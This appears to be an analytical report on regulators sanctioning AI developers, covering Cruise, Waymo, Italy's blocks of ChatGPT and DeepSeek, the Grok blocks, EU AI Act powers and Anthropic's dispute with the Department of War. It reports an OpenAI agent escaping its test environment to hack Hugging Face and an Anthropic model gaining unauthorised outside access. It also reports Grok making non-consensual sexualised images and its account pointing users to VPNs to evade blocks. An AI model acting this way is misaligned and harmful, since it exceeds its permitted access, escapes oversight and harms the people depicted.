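A supply ban also gives its targets a reason to find other suppliers. Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company that has also faced US export restrictions, has replaced some American technology by developing AI chips and an operating system, but at great expense. According to a November 2026 report on Caixin Global's *ZTE Sanctioned* page, these products brought Huawei close to record revenue, but research spending took up nearly 26% of that revenue and profit fell by more than 30%.

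## Cruise and Waymo: California's limits on driverless cars

Besides cutting off a company's suppliers, as happened to ZTE, a government can withdraw an AI developer's right to offer its service. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company gave officials an incomplete account of the accident. In November 2026 the state barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from freeways, but they continued to carry passengers in cities.

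A robotaxi company in California needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and deploy driverless cars, and authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, according to its announcement, *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023). The same month, after a Cruise car struck a fire engine, the DMV halved Cruise's limit of 300 driverless cars in the city, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

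### The collision and Cruise's account of it

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

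Cruise's staff spoke to three agencies the next day and told none of them about the dragging. The table combines the DMV's order with the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) and the *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency.

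| Agency | What it first received | When Cruise completed the account |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Video that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped | 13 October, with the full video |
| Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call that left out the dragging | 19 October, with the full video |
| NHTSA | The full video, but a written report that left out the dragging | 3 November, with a corrected report |

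Cruise disputed the DMV's version and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later gave an explanation that partly fits both versions. According to Cruise's summary, its staff played or tried to play the full video, but transmission problems kept officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody mentioned it aloud. Luu, who published detailed notes on the firm's report, adds that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the accident.

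The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no intent to deceive regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two may not contradict each other, since the charge concerned the written report and the firm's conclusion concerned the briefings. But Cruise's admission to prosecutors deserves more weight than the conclusion of a firm it was paying.

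### The suspension and the fines

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after receiving the full video. The main reasons given in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The car in the collision was operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV suspended the driverless-testing permit too because it feared the test cars would behave the same way.

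The suspension had no fixed term, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. In the meantime, police could impound any car it ran under a suspended permit, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The company could demand a hearing within 60 days, but this would not pause the suspension. The order ended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars, because that authority depended on the DMV permit.

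The fines came much later. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, gives the Justice Department's terms, and Claims Journal (2024) reports the state commission's penalty.

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine |
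| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of monitoring |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The three fines total about $2.1 million. The state commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days that it withheld the full facts. That is $50 per day for each of the 150 driverless cars that the DMV still allowed in San Francisco, which a taxi can earn in a few rides. A fine of that size would give a company little reason to report an accident that might lead to the loss of its permit.

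Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000. The final $112,500 was the maximum under only one of the provisions the commission had cited, though news reports described it simply as the maximum. Another provision allows up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day as a separate offence, so if it applied to Cruise, the same 15 days could have cost $1.5 million. SFist (2024) also criticised the commission for relying on the report Cruise had paid for, after San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation. The judge approved the settlement because it would free staff to oversee Cruise instead of litigating.

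The conditions of the federal settlements affected Cruise more than the payments did. NHTSA required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Under the Justice Department's agreement, Cruise had to run a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it failed to meet the terms.

### What the suspension caused and what Cruise chose

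The DMV's order applied only in California. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide, and a month after the collision it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. Its co-founders and nine other leaders resigned or lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its workforce, CBT News reported. Prosecutors later counted in Cruise's favour the fact that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

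No order required the national halt, the layoffs or the dismissals. The suspension prompted the halt, but Cruise also had its own reasons to stop. The same software drove its cars in every city, and another accident elsewhere could have ended its chances of regaining the California permits.

Cruise stayed in business after the suspension. Its permit to carry passengers in California was still suspended in June 2024, NBC Bay Area reported, but by that autumn the company was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, more than a year after the suspension, citing the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition.

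Cruise was already making heavy losses before the collision, so the suspension can't have cost it much current profit. The larger cost was delay. A company that loses money every month needs its parent to believe that profits will come, and the suspension pushed them further away while most of the bills continued. General Motors might have lost patience anyway, and it is impossible to say how much sooner it did so because of the suspension. The case does suggest that exclusion can threaten a young AI company that has no profits for a fine to take, but only if its investors are already close to giving up. (The closure also removed one of Waymo's main competitors.)

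### Waymo's freeway bar

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and the DMV imposed an earlier set of restrictions. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and filed a federal recall that described more than a dozen such incursions. It updated the software and gradually returned to the freeways from late July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

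The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California freeways, for paid rides and testing. The agency called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited the danger to construction workers, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

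Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company was still providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Waymo said that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, called them "largely isolated" and promised to work with officials on returning to freeways. The DMV gave no timetable, and Waymo does not appear to have regained access since.

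The DMV barred Waymo only from freeways, so Waymo lost much less than Cruise did. That probably made it easier for the DMV to act after incidents that had hurt nobody. But a second freeway suspension within six months suggests that the first was not very effective. Either the DMV accepted the July repair on too little evidence, or the tests that Waymo passed did not resemble the road closures its cars later encountered.

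### Why California could act within days

The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident, while the EPA took more than two and a half years to suspend BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Much of the difference is due to California requiring a permit in advance. A company that needs permission to operate can lose it as soon as the regulator finds an unreasonable risk, and must then prove that it has fixed the fault. Without a permit system, the regulator would usually have to build a case for banning a lawful business while that business continued to operate.

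Mandatory reporting made it harder for Cruise to hide the accident. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within one day of learning of it and again on the tenth day, and the state commission required copies of whatever the company had to send the DMV. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, which shows the value of reporting to several agencies. Such rules make a sanction more likely, but they are less useful for near misses. Waymo's November incidents involved no crash, but the highway patrol witnessed one of them and a video of it spread widely.

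Robotaxis are also easy to identify and stop, because each belongs to a known company and a police officer can impound it. California has since added DMV rules that let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported that breaking the two-minute rule may lead to limits on the company's permit or to suspension.

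General-purpose AI models have only some of these features:

| Feature | Driverless cars in California | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Permit before release | Required for driverless testing, deployment and passenger service | Generally not required in the United States |
| Mandatory reporting | Crashes, to state and federal agencies | Some serious incidents, in some jurisdictions |
| Identifiable product | Yes, each car | Yes for a model on the developer's own servers; difficult for copies that users have downloaded |
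| Regulator able to stop it | Yes, the DMV | Rare |

Lawmakers have copied the reporting requirement most readily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law requires a developer to obtain a permit before releasing a model. A regulator may therefore learn about a dangerous fault quickly but have no quick way to stop the service.

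A model on a developer's own servers would be easier to switch off than a fleet of cars, if a regulator had the power to order it. Deciding what to switch off would be harder. The DMV could set different limits for freeways and city streets because the cars track their location. A general-purpose model may use the same ability to fix a company's software and to attack it, so a ban on one use would depend on the developer telling the two apart.

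### The safety cost of removing a safer driver

If a robotaxi crashes less often than a human driver, taking it off the road may cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo, which has the strongest evidence for this argument, says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

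An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Across roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

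The IIHS rates allow a rough estimate of how many more crashes a full suspension would cause. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides average five miles each and human drivers replace all of them, those 2.5 million miles would produce about ten crashes a week instead of three. The difference would be smaller if some passengers took a train or stayed at home. Still, a regulator that suspended the whole service over a fault confined to freeways would accept those extra crashes for little benefit.

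The argument is weaker against the freeway bar itself. Waymo had carried passengers on freeways for only about six months by the end of June, so most of the miles in its record probably come from other roads. Crash statistics also leave out cars that drive through a closed work zone without hitting anyone. A fleet with an excellent average safety record could still seriously endanger construction workers, particularly because every car runs the same software and may repeat the same mistake; three cars entered the Burlingame closure.

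Another reason for caution, according to Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted by Sataua, is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Miles driven by an older version may not show how safe the current one is. Reimer also thinks robotaxis need to be far safer than human drivers to expand, although a regulator that waited for them to meet that standard would leave more of the driving to people in the meantime.

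Nobody can calculate a crash rate for most other companies, because they must report crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the researchers also discarded about a quarter of the crash reports, mostly because they were duplicates, covered crashes off public roads or did not describe real crashes. NHTSA made Cruise report its mileage by postcode, but only in the settlement it signed almost a year after the suspension. If NHTSA had required those figures from the start, the DMV could have estimated how many crashes the suspension would prevent or cause.

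## National blocks on chatbots and the EU's power to withdraw a model

Most countries do not require chatbots to have a permit like the one California withdrew from Cruise, so governments have used laws written for other purposes to stop them. Italy used privacy law against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. From August 2026 the European Commission can demand, under a law written for AI, that a developer withdraw a model from the whole EU market.

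| | ChatGPT, Italy | DeepSeek, Italy | Grok, Indonesia | Grok, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A data breach and doubts about the use of personal data | A consumer group's complaint and an inadequate reply | Sexualised images of real people | Sexualised images of real people |
| Legal basis | EU privacy law | EU privacy law | A 2020 regulation on online services | Interim restriction by the communications regulator |
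| Start | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 |
| Length | About four weeks | No end date | About three weeks | 12 days |
| Terms of return | Clearer notices, a way to object, an age question | Correcting the breaches of privacy law | Written commitments and continued checks | Confirmation of extra safeguards |
| Fine | €15 million, later annulled | None with the order | None reported | None reported |

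### ChatGPT: four weeks of blocking and three years of litigation

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an "immediate temporary limitation", which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes as unprecedented. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator stop a company from processing people's data. A chatbot cannot answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI itself blocked Italian users.

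OpenAI restored the service at the end of April. By then it had explained more clearly how it used personal data, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. These changes were easy to make, and a child could get past the age question by lying. But OpenAI made them within a month, while the Garante took until December 2024 to announce a fine.

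ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the grounds for the fine. The Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify ages. It also said that OpenAI had never run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. The block had therefore led to new notices and controls but had not settled whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data. Some of the alleged breaches predated the changes, so the fine does not prove that the changes failed. The Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million (about $15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*) and run a six-month campaign in the Italian media.

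The Court of Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court needed only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that the Garante had no jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company established in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

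The judgment did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The judgment also left national regulators an exception for urgent measures, so they may be able to block a chatbot temporarily in an emergency even when they cannot fine the developer. OpenAI lost a month of Italian business because of the block, while the fine has so far led only to legal fees and whatever trouble the litigation caused.

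### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, after a complaint from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, why, and where they stored it. The companies had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR.

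The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website and that those with existing accounts could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy and was therefore subject to the GDPR. On 30 January it ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The breaches it listed included storing the data in China without the required safeguards, publishing a privacy policy only in English, and failing to appoint a representative in the EU. The order calls the limitation "definitive", but D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that it lasts until the companies resolve the problems.

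OpenAI had obeyed a similar order by closing its service to Italians, but DeepSeek obeyed only in part. Longo later reported, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, that the website still worked in Italy, as did copies of the app that people had already downloaded. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers to point out the offence, but it could not require them to block the site. Italian law gives other authorities that power over pirated football and illegal betting, but nobody had extended it to privacy. The Garante told Longo's newspaper that it would be impossible to enforce its measures without such a power.

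Other regulators tried to reach DeepSeek through companies that do have a European presence. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its apps from the German app stores or meet the legal requirements for sending data to China. When it did neither, the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, and EU law required both companies to review the report. The ZTE ban used American suppliers in a similar way, but Apple and Google could decide for themselves whether the apps were illegal.

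DeepSeek has cooperated with at least one Italian authority. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed an investigation into whether the company properly warned consumers that its chatbot can produce false information. It did so without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek agreed to display permanent warnings in Italian and invest in reducing such errors. The concession is odd because DeepSeek had denied being in the Italian market. The most likely explanation is that a warning under a chat window costs almost nothing, whereas satisfying the Garante could mean changing where and how DeepSeek stores its users' data.

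### Grok: promises and recurrence

Grok's image generator, added in 2025, included a "spicy mode" for adult content. By early January 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, were giving Grok photographs of real people and asking it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

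Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Indonesia relied on a regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. The regulator called its block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

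Malaysia and Indonesia both accepted X's commitments on Grok before they could know whether the commitments would work. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after meeting X's representatives (The Star, *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)*, 2026). The regulator said that X had confirmed the extra safeguards but, as The Sun Malaysia pointed out, did not say what they were. Indonesia began restoring access about a week later. Antara, the Indonesian news agency, reported that X had promised in writing to strengthen its technical safeguards, restrict some features, tighten its internal policies and respond faster to incidents. The ministry said it would keep checking and would block Grok again if it found violations.

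On 9 January, before either block, X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, after both blocks, it announced that Grok would no longer produce sexualised images in public posts on X, and promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming them. By then, Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's revenue, and India had given xAI 72 hours to report on its own changes. X was therefore under pressure in larger markets than Indonesia and Malaysia, so the blocks can be only part of the reason for its changes.

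Public posts of these images declined, but the chatbot kept making them in private. Nine Reuters reporters tested this with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, telling Grok that the people pictured had not consented, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and still did so for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia had lifted its block. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so better safeguards were possible.

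The reporters worked in the United States and Britain and asked for bikinis and humiliating poses, not full nudity. Grok may have been stricter in Malaysia and Indonesia, where X's unspecified legal restrictions might have applied. But the problem persisted across the service as a whole. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available. On 23 November, two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, alleging that they had avoided safeguards when designing Grok (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia appears to have reimposed its block.

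### Getting round a block, or leaving

Governments usually block a service by telling internet providers not to connect customers to its addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by sending the user's traffic through a server in another country. The internet provider sees only a connection to that server, and the chatbot service treats the user as being in that country. A VPN also works when the company itself blocks a country's users. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok's account on X apologised for the blocks and suggested a VPN.

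A block that users can evade can still hurt the developer, because many casual users will switch to a rival rather than install a VPN. It does much less to prevent abusive images, because people determined to make them have a strong reason to get round it. It also doesn't reach users in other countries. Indonesia's officials were worried about images made from photographs of Indonesian residents, but anyone abroad could still make them while the block was in force.

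Some developers may prefer losing a small market to complying with its rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a forecast written before the EU had passed its AI law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue that the size of the EU market gives companies a reason to comply, whereas they might abandon a smaller one. Companies have more reason to comply if they can sell the same version everywhere, since this spreads the cost over all their customers. Neither reason applies in a country with few customers and unusual rules.

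Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year in a country and would have to spend $30 million a year to meet its rules. The developer will leave. If it has no assets there, threatening a $100 million fine won't change its decision, because the most the country can take is the $10 million a year it was already going to give up. S in the deterrence condition therefore cannot exceed what the market is worth to the developer. The country can raise that limit only by acting with other countries, or by acting through a supplier or app store that the developer also needs elsewhere.

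### The EU's powers, step by step

The EU can threaten the loss of 27 national markets at once. Its AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The enforcement body is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, identifies the main provisions, which work as follows:

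1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, either because the documents leave doubts about compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures that would bring the developer into compliance or reduce a serious risk. The AI Office may discuss these with the developer first, and the Commission can make the developer's commitments binding.
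4. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is meant to reach customers who already have the product.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer can be fined before the other steps are complete, since giving misleading information or refusing access can itself make it liable.

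A developer that ignores a request to withdraw its model also faces a fine. These articles do not let the Commission order internet providers to block the model, which Indonesia and Malaysia could do within days. This may not matter much if the developer has offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe, but with a company in DeepSeek's position, the Commission could have a valid order and no means of carrying it out, as the Garante did in 2025.

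In 2026 an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, and its rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

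Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the new ban as much as it needed to enforce existing law. The Commission had opened an investigation into X over Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it had classed child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". More than ten months into the investigation, the Commission had not reached a decision.

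### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has used the first of its new powers by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The August date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler is a lawyer who advises companies on EU compliance.

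The AI Office sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

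On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. It had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with actual incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It does not appear to have taken any of these measures since, or to have fined a developer under these powers. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still describing questions to the two companies, along with appeals from civil society for full enforcement.

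Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. One likely difficulty is that the OpenAI agent was being tested at the time, while much of the Act concerns models that a developer has placed on the EU market. A withdrawal, like any market ban, would not stop such tests.

### Why a downloaded model cannot be recalled

Withdrawal and recall work well for a hosted service. ChatGPT's users send their questions to computers that OpenAI controls or rents, and they never hold a copy of the model. If the Commission demanded a recall, OpenAI could stop answering requests from the EU within hours, which would cut off every customer there except those using VPNs.

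Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, for the public to download. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without contacting the developer, even offline. The developer can delete its own download page and ask sharing platforms to do the same, which would make new copies harder to find. But it has no list of everyone who downloaded the weights and no way to switch off their copies. People who have a copy can keep it indefinitely, retrain the model to remove safeguards, and pass it on under another name.

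Others can run copies of DeepSeek's model, so the Italian order could restrict the company's own chatbot but not those copies. This gap may have been harmless or even helpful for the Garante's purposes, because an Italian firm that runs the model on its own machines sends no personal data to China and so avoids the main problem the order addressed. If the danger were the model's capabilities, such as helping people break into computer networks, a recall would fail because the copies would remain in use.

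A regulator could still demand that cloud companies in its territory stop offering a downloadable model, which would remove it from most ordinary business use. It could also fine the developer or restrict its later releases. These steps might deter other developers from releasing dangerous models, but they would not retrieve copies already downloaded. To prevent harm from an open model, a regulator has to examine it and act before the developer publishes the weights.

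## Anthropic and the US Department of War

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its Claude models removed from military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on the department's use of Claude, one against lethal autonomous warfare and one against mass surveillance of Americans. The case tests how far the government's power to exclude an AI developer extends, but because Anthropic had not broken a safety rule, it provides no evidence on whether exclusion makes developers follow such rules.

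### From a contract to an ultimatum

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contractual terms for the department always prohibited the two uses, but the company could not see what officials asked Claude to do on military systems and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

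In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

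Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

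### Two announcements and two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post of his own. He announced the designation and prohibited any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies began cutting off access to Claude that day.

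The legal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March. The next day Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes, known by their US Code numbers as section 3252 and section 4713. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. According to the company's appeals court brief, Anthropic (2026), the section 4713 determination itself did not arrive until 19 March. By then the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

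On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the two announcements and the section 3252 designation in California, and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to block the section 4713 designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*), so that exclusion stayed in force.

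### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed the original version of section 3252 in 2010 because it feared foreign powers would tamper with military computer systems. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers more agencies and more kinds of threat. The table draws on Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and, for the missing notice rule, the legal publication Lawfare.

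| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | That "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Systems covered | National security systems | A wider class of government information technology |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
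| Notice to the supplier | None | Before the exclusion, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies delay |
| Reach | Contracts and subcontracts for the covered systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court review | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Debarment is generally based on past misconduct and has a time limit. To designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth needed only to find a risk of future harm, and his section 3252 letter set no end date. In an ordinary debarment, the agency also tells the firm what allegations it must answer, but Anthropic learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it had sued.

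A designation is milder than debarment in other ways. It applies to one agency's systems, while debarment shuts a firm out of contracts across the executive branch. Neither statute let Hegseth forbid private dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors, and the government later conceded that he had no such authority. The Justice Department also told the California court that contractors could go on using Claude for other customers. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. That concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a sabotaged model could hide faults in the software it wrote. The Justice Department added that the Department of War could forbid this use separately.

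### The department's account of the risk

In his assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. He described Claude as a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had demanded restrictive terms, sought a role in approving operations and aired the dispute in the press.

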